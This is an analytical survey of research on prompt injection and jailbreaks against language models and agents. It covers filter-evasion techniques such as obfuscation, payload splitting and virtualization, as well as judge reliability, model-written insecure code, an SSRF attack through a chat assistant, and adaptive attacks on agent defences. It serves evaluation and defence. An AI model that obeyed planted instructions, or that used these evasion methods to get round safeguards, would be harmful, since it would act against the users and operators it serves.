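Databases once had a similar problem. Programs send commands to many databases in a language called SQL. If a website builds a search command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, punctuation in that text can end the search term early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. This is called SQL injection. Parameterised queries prevent it because the website sends the command with a gap for the visitor's text and sends the text separately.

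David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre, warns developers not to assume that they can fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection, because a model only has a sequence of tokens to continue. Developers can mark some tokens as data or train the model to prioritise their own instructions, but in his view these methods impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that doesn't inherently make one. He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have as thorough a fix as SQL injection.

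The task itself adds to the difficulty. While a database can store a CV without interpreting it, the recruiting assistant has to interpret the CV, including any instructions in it, without following them.

David C prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". Blocking known attack phrases is a weak defence, because an attacker can always rephrase. Developers should assume that whoever writes the text a model reads may be able to use its tools, and restrict those tools accordingly. He recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes text from some party drops to that party's privileges. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then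 have only the tools its owner would give the stranger. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong technology.

He also fears that history will repeat itself. SQL injection first drew attention in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010. It became rare on websites only after a decade of break-ins and leaks led to better defaults, even though the flaw had a reliable fix.

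Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, tried to turn the difficulty into a theorem. A model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and a given token gets the same vector whoever wrote it. Suppose that someone tries to tell from the model's internal numbers whether a piece of text came from a trusted source, and that trusted and untrusted sources are equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

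½(1 − TV).

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of numbers produced by trusted and untrusted text. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, even the best possible detector is wrong 1 per cent of the time.

The formula is standard, but there is dispute over whether the distributions overlap. They clearly do for the initial vectors. In a model's deeper layers, which also reflect each token's position and context, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap without proving it. They also argue that finite training cannot guarantee that a model will treat every possible encoding of the same content alike, but this doesn't show that the model will fail. Their claim that perfect prevention is mathematically impossible depends on these assumptions, and it doesn't cover systems in which separate software authorises the model's tools.

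Developers may also be able to redesign models to separate instructions from data. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) introduced the first quantitative measure of this separation and found that none of the nine models it examined had a dedicated mechanism for it. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes one that rotates the vectors of data tokens so that the model can more easily tell data from instructions.

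### Repeated attempts

None of these theorems gives the chance that a particular attack will succeed. Even if the chance is small, an attacker can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If *p* is 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. The attacker has an even chance after 69 attempts and a 95 per cent chance after about 300. To keep the risk over 100 attempts to 1 per cent, a developer would have to reduce *p* to about 0.01 per cent.

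Small success rates are also hard to measure. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's finding that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. This is a strong result, especially as OpenAI had said the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. But if the scenarios were independent and equally difficult, attacks with a true success rate of 2.3 per cent would still fail in all 129 about one time in twenty. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts.

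Published figures for repeated prompt injection are lower than they would be if attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.5, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives those for the two later models. The tests may have differed, so the useful comparison is within each row.

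| Model | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

Differences between targets probably explain much of the gap. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. The formula described each request well, but the average across requests rose more slowly because a few had a very low chance of success. Suppose that an attack works 2 per cent of the time on half of all applications and never works on the other half. The average success rate is 1 per cent for one attempt, but after 100 attempts it is only 43 per cent, not the 63 per cent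 the formula would give if every application had a 1 per cent chance. The average also understates the risk to applications in the vulnerable half, where the figure is 87 per cent.

Attempts can also fail to be independent for other reasons. If a model always picks the most likely next token, a hundred copies of the same prompt count as one attempt. The formula underestimates the success of an attacker who learns from each refusal, and overestimates it if the provider suspends the attacker's account. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine their attempts, so a developer who logs failed tool calls may notice them early.

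Such monitoring is harder when an attacker plants one text on a web page and a hundred people's assistants read it, because the attempts then come from the accounts of a hundred honest users. The outcomes are also correlated, since the assistants read the same words and many may run on the same model. A text that fails against one assistant will probably fail against most of the others, and one that works may work against nearly all.

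## Controlled tests of content safeguards

Researchers estimate how often real safeguards miss harmful requests by taking requests that a provider forbids, disguising them in different ways and counting how many get through. Kang and colleagues tested OpenAI's safeguards this way soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

### The 2023 experiment

The researchers tested five malicious uses: hate speech, the promotion of conspiracy theories, phishing for personal information, scams that take money directly, and fake customer praise for products. Each use had five scenarios, such as a lottery scam or an invented charity, for a total of 25. They first tried a plain request for each scenario, then rewrote it with a template for each of their three attack classes: obfuscation, payload splitting and virtualization.

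An attempt counted as a success if it triggered none of OpenAI's three safeguards: the prompt filter, the output filter and the model's trained refusals.

| | Hate speech | Conspiracy theories | Phishing | Scams | Product promotion | Successes in the 12 scenarios where the plain request failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% | 100% | 0 of 12 |
| Obfuscation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12 of 12 |
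| Payload splitting | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 11 of 12 |
| Virtualization | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12 of 12 |

Plain requests (first row) got through in every scam and product scenario and in three of the five phishing scenarios. In those 13 cases there was nothing to bypass, so a successful attack shows only that the disguise did not stop the request from getting through. Only the other 12 scenarios, ten on hate speech and conspiracy theories and two on phishing, tested whether an attack could bypass the safeguards.

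Kang and colleagues report an overall success rate of 92 per cent for payload splitting. This figure excludes the scenarios that passed without an attack, so it represents 11 of 12. Over all 25 scenarios, the rate would be 96 per cent.

The paper's main claim is that the attacks together bypassed OpenAI's defences 100 per cent of the time. This still holds after the correction, but with about half as much evidence. Twelve successes in twelve is also a small sample. Even if the scenarios had been chosen at random, which they weren't, an attack that worked 78 per cent of the time would succeed all twelve times in about one experiment in twenty.

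The table's 100 per cent applies to the final wording of each prompt, not to first attempts. Kang and colleagues report that they needed fewer than ten attempts to write each one. For example, the input filter caught a prompt for a disaster-relief scam when it used only obfuscation or only payload splitting, but missed a version that combined the two. Still, fewer than ten attempts is very little work, and they say that writing the prompts took no special expertise.

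The experiment is good evidence that simple disguises defeated the early-2023 safeguards against hate speech and conspiracy theories. For fraud, the use that the paper's economic argument depends on, the baseline result is more important, because a fraudster could usually get a scam email without an attack. Kang and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may not have considered scams and product promotion malicious. If so, the gap was in OpenAI's policy, and even a filter that interpreted program-like prompts perfectly would not have closed it.

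### Quality and cost of the scam emails

A disguised request might get past a filter and still produce text that would deceive no one. Kang and colleagues therefore had five models each write ten emails for each of five scams. They also wrote a sceptical reply from the target and had the model answer it. Three people rated each email from 1 to 5.

Raters gave the first emails from ChatGPT an average of 4.42 for convincingness, and those from text-davinci-003, another instruction-tuned OpenAI model, 4.31. The original GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning, scored 1.66. GPT2-XL, an older untuned model, scored 1.94, and text-ada-001, a small model with instruction tuning, scored 2.26. Tuning alone was evidently not enough, and Kang and colleagues attribute the higher scores to both scale and instruction following. When the emails had to fit a target's age, gender and circumstances, such as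 sudden medical debt, ChatGPT scored 4.26 for personalisation and 4.10 for convincingness.

The raters saw no scam emails written by people, so their scores show that ChatGPT wrote better scams than older models, but not whether it matched a practised fraudster. Raters who found an email convincing would not necessarily have sent money in response. The study also did not compare emails from disguised and plain requests to the same model, so it cannot show whether the disguise itself lowered the emails' quality.

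The cost estimates need more caution. To estimate the cost of human writing, Kang and colleagues took the lowest hourly wage in a 2007 report on call centres, about $1.24, and adjusted it for inflation to $1.80. At that wage, a median call of 3 minutes 20 seconds costs $0.10, which they used as the cost of one email written by a person. A second estimate started from the $4 that a 50-word summary had cost in another study and, after allowances for cheaper labour and faster writing, came to $0.15 to $0.45 an email.

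The researchers estimated that generating an email of average length with text-davinci-003 cost $0.0064, at $0.02 per 1,000 tokens. OpenAI had not published a price for ChatGPT, so they used an outside estimate of $0.0003 per token and got $0.016 per email.

These two figures are inconsistent. At the text-davinci-003 price, $0.0064 buys 320 tokens. At $0.0003 per token, an email of that length would cost $0.096, almost the same as the human estimate of $0.10. The $0.016 would buy only about 53 tokens, or some 40 words. The case for a large saving in early 2023 therefore depended mainly on text-davinci-003, although raters found its emails nearly as convincing as ChatGPT's.

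All the model figures are marginal costs, meaning the cost of one more email once the attacker has a working prompt. They leave out the time spent finding that prompt, replacing banned accounts and checking the results. That time adds little to the cost per email for an attacker who sends a million, but a good deal for one who sends fifty.

Only the cost claim in the paper's abstract changed between the preprint and the 2024 workshop version. The preprint's abstract said that generating the text was likely to cost less than human effort, while the 2024 abstract said it was 125 to 500 times cheaper. The preprint's own figures give a ratio of only about 6 to 16. If the human estimate was still $0.10 per email, generating one would have to cost between $0.0002 and $0.0008. Falling prices, which the preprint predicted, could explain much of the difference.

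### After disclosure

Kang and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI on 3 January 2023, and the company replied six days later that it was aware of the issues. It then updated its models, and many of the original prompts stopped working, but modified versions of the prompts still produced malicious text.

The paper gives no count for the modified versions, so it is hard to say how much the update helped; an attacker might have needed to change one word or to spend an afternoon on it. The paper also omits the experiment's prompts, which were offered to researchers on request, so nobody can recheck the table from the paper alone. But the outcome is what one would expect if OpenAI had blocked particular wordings without changing the model's ability to join and interpret text.

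### Thirty attacks on ten models

Later studies test far more attacks, and increasingly use the same requests and judge for all of them. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) converted 30 published jailbreaks into runnable code and tried them on ten models. They took the requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions, and used GPT-4o to judge every answer. They report attack success rates, the share of attempts the judge counted as successful.

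| Average over | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, all 30 attacks | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o, all 30 attacks | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, all 30 attacks | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.1, all 30 attacks | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, all 30 attacks | 9.1% |
| Formal wrappers (3 attacks), all ten models | 66.0% |
| Contextual wrappers (11 attacks), all ten models | 60.1% |
| Linguistic reframing (3 attacks), all ten models | 39.3% |
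| Attacks that revise the prompt after each reply (6), all ten models | 60.3% |
| Attacks that adapt without using the replies (3), all ten models | 49.4% |

The newer models did much better on average, but the averages are less reassuring when an attacker can choose the attack. Six of the 30 attacks never worked on GPT-5.1, but one worked 94 per cent of the time and a variant of the same method worked 90 per cent of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights OpenAI has published, resisted half the attacks completely but failed 82 per cent of the time against one.

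Formal wrappers put the request into code, a database query, an equation or some other structured form, which makes them the family of attacks closest to the program-like prompts of 2023. They had the highest average success rate of any family, but that average covers only three attacks. On GPT-5.1 they succeeded 65.2 per cent of the time, compared with 26.0 per cent for attacks that hide the request and have the model reconstruct it. On GPT-OSS-120B, formal wrappers succeeded only 2.1 per cent of the time.

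Fang and colleagues suggest that developers train commercial assistants to handle structured requests well, which gives these attacks more capability to exploit, while developers can let a research model refuse anything suspicious. This is plausible, but the study doesn't report how often either model refuses harmless code and queries. If GPT-OSS-120B also refuses many of those, part of its advantage comes from overblocking.

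Family averages can also depend on very few methods. On GPT-5.1, attacks that generate many random variants of a prompt averaged 50.9 per cent, compared with 26.8 per cent for those that revise the prompt after each reply. But the random-variant family contains only five attacks. Two of them reached 94 and 90 per cent, and the other three averaged about 23.5 per cent. On GPT-4 the order was reversed, with revision attacks averaging 71.5 per cent and random-variant attacks 45.0 per cent.

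Fang and colleagues also ran each attack with the settings from its original paper, so some attacks used many more tokens per request than others. When they repeated the original experiments, their results differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points, in either direction. A gap of a few points between two attacks is therefore very weak evidence that one works better than the other.

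All ten models predate the frontier models of 2026, for which there is less evidence. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports a small pilot in which 4 of 15 automated conversations got past the safeguards of three leading models.

### Judges that disagree about the same answers

Almost all of these figures depend on a language model to classify answers as successes or failures. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the judge affects the results. They wrote 60 malicious questions, applied 11 jailbreak methods to each and sent the resulting 660 prompts to GPT-4o mini. After discarding answers that contained a refusal phrase, they labelled 330 of the rest by hand. They counted an answer as a success if it reflected a correct understanding of the question and was complete, clear and on topic.

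The published figures imply that 73 of the 330 answers, or 22 per cent, met this standard. Most of the answers that weren't refusals were also unsuccessful.

They then gave the same answers to eight existing judging methods. The last column below is calculated from each method's reported precision (the share of the answers it marked as successes that were real successes) and recall (the share of real successes that it marked as such).

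| Judging method | Accuracy | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | | 22% |
| Judge from the JailbreakRadar benchmark | 29.1% | 92% |
| Scoring prompt from the PastTense attack paper | 69.4% | 42% |
| Llama classifier trained for the task | 80.3% | 35% |
| Judge prompt from the HarmBench benchmark | 79.7% | 34% |
| StrongREJECT, which scores refusal, detail and persuasiveness | 80.9% | 8% |
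| Refusal keywords, then the Llama Guard filter | 77.9% | 0% |

The reported success rate for identical answers could range from 0 to 92 per cent, depending on the judge. Accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a judge. The method based on Llama Guard detected none of the 73 successes but still classified 78 per cent of answers correctly, because most answers were failures. Only three of the eight methods were more accurate.

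Huang and colleagues blame much of the error on what they call jailbreak noise, the extra material that a jailbreak leads the model to produce, such as a story around the answer. Their method removes this material and then judges what remains. It agreed with the human labels 97.3 per cent of the time. Some of its lead over the other judges comes from the fact that Huang and colleagues set the standard, labelled the answers and built the method, while several of the other judges were designed to assess something else, such as whether a response breaks a provider's policy.

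The effect of a judge's errors can be written down. If a share *s* of answers are real successes, the judge finds a share *R* of them and also wrongly counts a share *F* of the failures, then it will report

*A* = *sR* + (1 − *s*)*F*.

For the HarmBench prompt, *R* was 0.81 and *F* about 0.21. If only 2 per cent of a model's unrefused answers were real successes, this judge would label about 22 per cent as successes. False positives matter most when real successes are rare, as they should be when safeguards are good. Outright refusals reduce the problem because most judges recognise them.

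A shared judge, like the one Fang and colleagues used, makes a comparison fairer but doesn't remove this error. If one attack's answers contain more noise than another's, the judge may overrate one attack and underrate the other.

### Answers that are fluent and wrong

An answer to a harmful question may be complete but not work. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) collected 154 answers from models that had chosen, from a list of options, to give a harmful-looking answer with deliberate errors. Five judging methods, all running on Gemini 3 Flash, counted between 57 and 96 per cent of these answers as successful jailbreaks.

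Wu and colleagues' own method, SEAV, divides an answer into steps, checks each step against web searches and then checks their order. It still passed 42 per cent of the answers that were meant to be wrong. With GLM-5 as the underlying model the figure was 18 per cent, so changing the model made more difference than using SEAV instead of its best rival. Nobody verified that all 154 answers were wrong, so some of those that passed may have been correct.

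Several judges were poor at assessing the order of steps. Wu and colleagues took 137 ordinary how-to guides from wikiHow and moved steps so that at least one came before something it depended on. StrongREJECT changed its verdict in 1.5 per cent of the cases it had originally passed. A plain language-model judge changed its verdict in 72 per cent, but also in 27 per cent when the new order was just as valid as the old one. The corresponding figures for SEAV were 61 and 10 per cent.

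They also rechecked 245 multi-step answers that four public benchmarks had recorded as successes. SEAV rejected 58 of them, about 24 per cent. The rate varied from none of 77 answers in one benchmark to 26 of 51 in another. No independent expert determined whether SEAV or the original labels were correct, but the results suggest that some published success rates overstate how much usable help an attacker got.

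Correcting for a judge's errors is hard because the same judge can be lenient in one study and strict in another, as StrongREJECT was. In the study by Wu and colleagues, it passed 96 per cent of the deliberately false answers and missed no successes in a separate set of 262 answers with human labels. In the study by Huang and colleagues, it found only about a quarter of the real successes. The two teams ran it on different models, gave it different answers and held it to different standards. Readers therefore cannot tell from the name of a study's judging method whether its success rate is too high or too low.

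Checking facts doesn't catch vagueness either. SEAV can pass a step that tells the reader to tighten something without saying how far. In a follow-up check of 553 answers, only about 60 per cent of the relevant ones contained enough detail to be useful. The deliberately false answers were the most detailed, at 86 per cent, so a judge that treats detail as a sign of quality could rate them too highly.

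Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse. Wu and colleagues cite work by Nikolić and colleagues, who used harmless questions with known solutions because harmful answers are difficult to grade. Some jailbreaks cut accuracy on mathematics problems by up to 92 per cent. Huang and colleagues object that such problems may not resemble real malicious requests. This is fair, but an attacker who needs correct technical instructions still has reason to worry about the loss of accuracy.

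### Matching the measure to the harm

The right standard depends on the use. About 95 per cent of the multi-step requests that Wu and colleagues examined asked for a procedure, and a procedure with a wrong step may be useless to an attacker. The five uses in Kang and colleagues' 2023 experiment are different. A conspiracy theory is already false, and a scam email only has to persuade someone. A judge that rejected answers for factual errors would miss most of the harm in both, so it was reasonable to measure convincingness.

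A provider may also care about any answer that breaks its policy, whether or not the answer is useful. Wu and colleagues accept that a model should refuse some requests regardless of how good its answer would have been. A provider could report both how often the model failed to refuse and how often its answer would have helped. A safeguard that reduces only the second rate makes jailbreaks less useful to attackers, but users will still see the model say things it shouldn't.

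A low attack success rate doesn't necessarily mean that a safeguard worked. Huang and colleagues retested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models with a smaller version of their judge. Newer models generally resisted the attacks better, but small models sometimes did better than large ones because they couldn't follow the jailbreak's complicated instructions and wandered off topic. A more capable successor might lose that protection unless its developer also improved the safeguards. Some methods also scored far below their original results because they had rewritten the request so much that the model answered a different question.

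Automated tests often use a language model as the attacker, and that model can fail. Owiredu-Ashley found in early trials that GPT-4 refused about 85 per cent of requests to write attacks, and trained a separate model to write them. In conversations of more than about 15 turns, that model drifted from its objective and began thanking its target for its insights. Even with a limit of ten turns and stricter instructions, it refused to attack three times, all against the same one of the three targets. Counting those refusals as successful resistance would have made that target look safer than it was.

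His pilot was also too small to establish much. He ran one conversation for each combination of target and objective, and used the same three models as both targets and judges. Even if the 15 conversations were independent and the judges made no mistakes, 4 successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 8 to 55 per cent.

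## Controlled tests of generated code and of applications that run it

Model-written code can look sound and still be vulnerable, so the judges that score jailbreaks are little help in testing it. Researchers instead run the code and check whether an attack on it works. They have tested whether model-written code is vulnerable and whether an outsider can make an application that acts on model output harm its owner.

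### How secure generated code is

In *Usability as a Weapon*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four models 75 programming tasks, three for each of 25 weakness classes. One task asked for a function that looks up a student in a structured file. A safe version passes the student's name to the search as a value, much as a parameterised query does, while an unsafe version pastes the name into the search expression. Each task had one set of tests for whether the program worked and another for whether it had the weakness.

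The researchers then added a new demand to each task that a model had solved correctly and securely, and counted how often the model now wrote working but vulnerable code. Each demand was an extra feature, an engineering constraint such as simplicity or speed, or a stated trade-off that put flexibility above the original security goal.

| Model | Correct and secure on the original tasks | Became vulnerable: extra feature | Became vulnerable: engineering constraint | Became vulnerable: stated trade-off |
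|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat | 65.3% | 85.7% | 61.2% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 72.0% | 85.2% | 57.4% | 98.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.3% | 83.3% | 61.1% | 97.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 73.3% | 81.8% | 56.4% | 94.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 failed 38 of the 75 tasks at baseline, but those programs were not necessarily all vulnerable, because a program that didn't work also counted as a failure.

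The 98.1 per cent for GPT-5.2-chat (53 of 54 tasks) is the study's most striking result but not its most worrying, because the requests in this condition ranked security below something else. A good assistant might have warned the developer, but a model that complied was doing roughly what the request said. The results for extra features and engineering constraints are better evidence that models abandon secure practice unprompted. A secure solution was supposed to exist in each of these cases, and a second model screened out demands that asked for insecure code outright. GPT-5.2-chat still wrote vulnerable code in 85.2 per cent of the cases with extra features and 57.4 per cent of those with engineering constraints.

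These rates also depend on repeated attempts, because the researchers allowed up to three rounds of new wording and counted a task as a success for the attacker if any round worked. For extra features, the average success rate was 51.3 per cent after one round and 83.6 per cent after all rounds. The researchers also compared each task with a longer version of it, so some of the loss may come from added complexity rather than the particular demand.

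Li and colleagues explain the results by arguing that models learn secure habits mostly implicitly, from patterns in their training code, and that an explicit demand in the prompt displaces those habits. The results for cryptography fit this explanation. The models gave correct and secure solutions to 93.3 per cent of those tasks, so they were able to write safe code, but every secure solution became vulnerable when the prompt stated a trade-off. The experiment observed only what the models wrote, so it can't confirm what happened in training.

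An attacker could exploit this without writing any code. Many software projects let anyone file a feature request, and a developer may hand that request to a coding model. The resulting code works, so a busy reviewer may accept it, and automated tests may miss the vulnerability. With Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, the benchmark's security tests missed 55.8 per cent of the vulnerabilities that engineering constraints produced. The researchers found those only by having a model write new test inputs for each program. The baseline figures may therefore be somewhat too high, because the original programs were counted as secure if they passed those same benchmark tests.

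Earlier attacks were more direct. Heibel and Lowd (2024), in *MaPPing Your Model*, planted fewer than 500 characters of instructions in the prompts of seven models. Every model wrote the intended vulnerability in at least 75 per cent of 16 scenarios, and GPT-4o did so in all 16. They ran each scenario once and did not check whether the code otherwise worked. The attack needed no jailbreak, because instructions such as fixing the starting value of a random number generator are normal in some programs. The models that were best at programming were also best at following the planted instructions. The attack that Li and colleagues studied is harder to spot, because the planted text doesn't have to describe the flaw.

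### A test application with an unrestricted tool

Even flawless code can do damage if an application lets a model choose what to do with it. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes eight classic web vulnerabilities that an attacker can exploit through a model. They include SQL injection, command injection, scripts that run in another user's browser, and records that a server returns without checking who requested them. In nearly every case the flaw lies in an ordinary component that trusts the model's output, and the model only gives the attacker a way to influence that component.

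Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian base five of the eight on cases that others had documented. They constructed the other three by analogy and tested only one of those, server-side request forgery. In this attack, the attacker gets a server to send requests to places the attacker cannot reach.

Their test application, TicketOracle, is a concert website with a chat assistant. The model behind the assistant has one tool, which fetches whatever web address the model gives it. The researchers deliberately left out any check on the address. An administrative service on the same machine can list and delete users. It accepts requests only from that machine, so outsiders can't reach it directly, but the assistant can.

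In four direct attacks, a user asked the assistant to probe the machine for running services, read user records, change data and report the result, or change data through an address that returns nothing. In the indirect attack, someone planted text in a concert review, and the assistant read it when an innocent user asked about the concert. The researchers tried each attack ten times on seven models in April 2026. They repeated the attacks with a stricter system prompt that listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others.

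| Model | Probe | Read records | Change data, with reply | Change data, no reply | Planted review | Planted review, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
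| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The stricter prompt stopped all four direct attacks on every model. It also helped GPT-oss against the planted review, but the same attack on Llama went from six successes to ten. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the hardening amplified the attack on Llama. This doesn't follow, because they had also added text to the review meant to defeat the list of permitted addresses, and either change could account for the difference. The result does show that such a list gives no guarantee when only the model enforces it.

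The zero success rates also need caution. Ten failures would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26 per cent even if the attempts had been independent. They weren't independent, because all ten took place in one conversation and the model could see its earlier refusals. Opus 4.6's refusals became shorter as the attempts went on, until they were close to single words. The researchers also did not tune their prompts to the models that resisted. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 are probably much harder to misuse in this way than Llama, but the experiment doesn't show how they would fare against a persistent attacker.

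A laboratory application like this can show that a chat message can lead to a deleted account, and that this depends on the model as well as the code around it. With identical code, the four direct attacks succeeded every time on one model and never on another. A firm that changes supplier, or whose supplier updates the model, could therefore become more or less vulnerable to such attacks without changing its own software.

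The TicketOracle experiment cannot establish how often such attacks succeed in production, or how many real applications put an unrestricted tool next to an unprotected administrative service. The researchers assumed that the attacker could guess the names of internal addresses, which is often but not always realistic. A real operator might notice the failed attempts in its logs, but might also have given the assistant far more tools and more valuable data than a concert website has.

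Results about fixed code carry over to production better than results about a model's behaviour. If the application builds the address itself from a validated concert number, the model cannot choose the address, whichever model the firm uses. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend this design, together with network rules that block requests to internal services, but they did not measure either.

### Benchmarks for agents

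AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, is a widely used test of prompt injection against agents. It simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and the messaging application Slack, and gives the agent tools to read and change things in them. Each test pairs a user's legitimate request with an attacker's goal, planted in something a tool returns. According to *SecOPD* (2026), version 1.2.1 has 949 such pairs, 560 of them in the office setting. After each test, software checks the state of the simulated world, for example whether a payment went to the attacker's account, so the results don't depend on a language model's judgement of an answer.

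The benchmark reports how often the agent completes the user's task without an attack, how often it does so during an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. All three measures matter because an agent could resist every attack by doing nothing. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports a less obvious case. With the default prompt, no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in the reported trials, but the researchers found in the records that the agent had often put off financial actions for which it lacked details. This might have been the right choice, but it is little evidence of whether the agent would resist an attacker who supplied the details. The researchers therefore added a prompt telling the agent that it had enough information to act.

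A larger problem is that AgentDojo's attack texts are fixed, so a filter can learn to recognise them while still missing other attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with attacks adapted to each defence, using large amounts of computing power and, in some tests, human attackers. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

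Two of these defences rely on the prompt alone. Spotlighting marks off part of the text so that the model can tell trusted material from untrusted, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against them, but an automated search that kept rewriting the attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Participants in a competition of over 500 people also found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

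In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built a less resource-intensive adaptive test and, unlike Nasr and colleagues, included defences that restrict what an agent can do. In each of six rounds, a language model reads the record of earlier attempts, suggests why they failed and writes a new one. The only feedback it receives is how often each attempt succeeded. They ran the test on 389 pairs of user and attacker tasks from AgentDojo, leaving out the office setting because agents there often completed neither task.

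The table gives their results for two of the five models. Usefulness is the share of 57 user tasks that the agent completed when there was no attack.

| Defence | What it does | GPT-4o-mini: usefulness | GPT-4o-mini: fixed attack | GPT-4o-mini: adapted attack | GPT-5.4-mini: usefulness | GPT-5.4-mini: adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 77.2% | 8.7% |
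| Reminder | Tells the model not to obey tool output | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% | 80.7% | 2.1% |
| Spotlighting | Marks off tool output | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% | 70.2% | 5.4% |
| PIGuard | Deletes sentences that a classifier flags | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% | 47.4% | 5.1% |
| DataFilter | Has a trained model remove planted instructions | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% | 71.9% | 4.6% |
| Progent | Limits tool calls to a policy made for the task | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 73.7% | 1.5% |
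| CaMeL | Plans before reading and tracks where data came from | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 1.8% |
| ROPE | Blocks sensitive values that came from untrusted text | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% | 66.7% | 1.8% |

PIGuard's results show most clearly why tests should not rely on fixed attacks. It stopped all the fixed attacks on every model, but adapted attacks got through 28.0 per cent of the time on GPT-4o-mini. In one case, the agent paid what looked like an ordinary bill with the attacker's account number on it. The text contained no sentence that read like a command. PIGuard also deleted so much harmless text that GPT-4o-mini completed 13 fewer of the 57 tasks.

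Small differences in the table mean little, because Ma and colleagues ran each test only once and a single task is worth 1.75 points of usefulness. With Progent, usefulness fell by 3.5 points on both models, a difference of two tasks. The adapted attack is sometimes less successful than the fixed one because Ma and colleagues required it to produce a new text, even where an old one worked better. A real attacker could use whichever was more effective.

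The attacker in this test is also fairly weak. It isn't told which defence is in use, has only six rounds, and must write one text that works on agents handling different requests. Progent uses a second language model to write and update its policy, and the researchers developed the attacks against a cheaper substitute for that model, which probably made the attacks less effective in the final test. The low figures for Progent and CaMeL are encouraging, but neither has been tested against attackers like those in the study by Nasr and colleagues.

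Ma and colleagues also sorted the requests by how much the user left open. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adapted attacks succeeded in 17.3 per cent of cases where the request stated the action and every detail, 31.1 per cent where it left details such as an amount to a document, and 54.2 per cent where it left the action itself to outside text, as in "do everything on my to-do list". The last figure comes from only 24 pairs, but the increase makes sense because an agent that is supposed to take instructions from a web page has little basis for rejecting one more.

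### Checking output and limiting permissions

The older engineering defences limit what the model's output can do instead of trying to recognise an attack. In TicketOracle, that would mean checking every address before fetching it.

Parameterised queries are not enough when the model writes the whole query, as the wholesaler's assistant did. For that case, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend a read-only database account, a list of permitted tables, and a program that parses each query and rejects destructive ones. They give no measurements for these either. A read-only account should still help because, by design, the database engine will reject a command to delete a table, whatever led the model to write it.

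A sandbox confines running code to certain files, network connections and system functions, which limits the damage from both mistakes and attacks. But as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, if an agent is allowed to send email, a planted instruction can still make it send out confidential data in a plausible message. The sandbox permits or blocks the mail connection regardless of where the message's contents came from.

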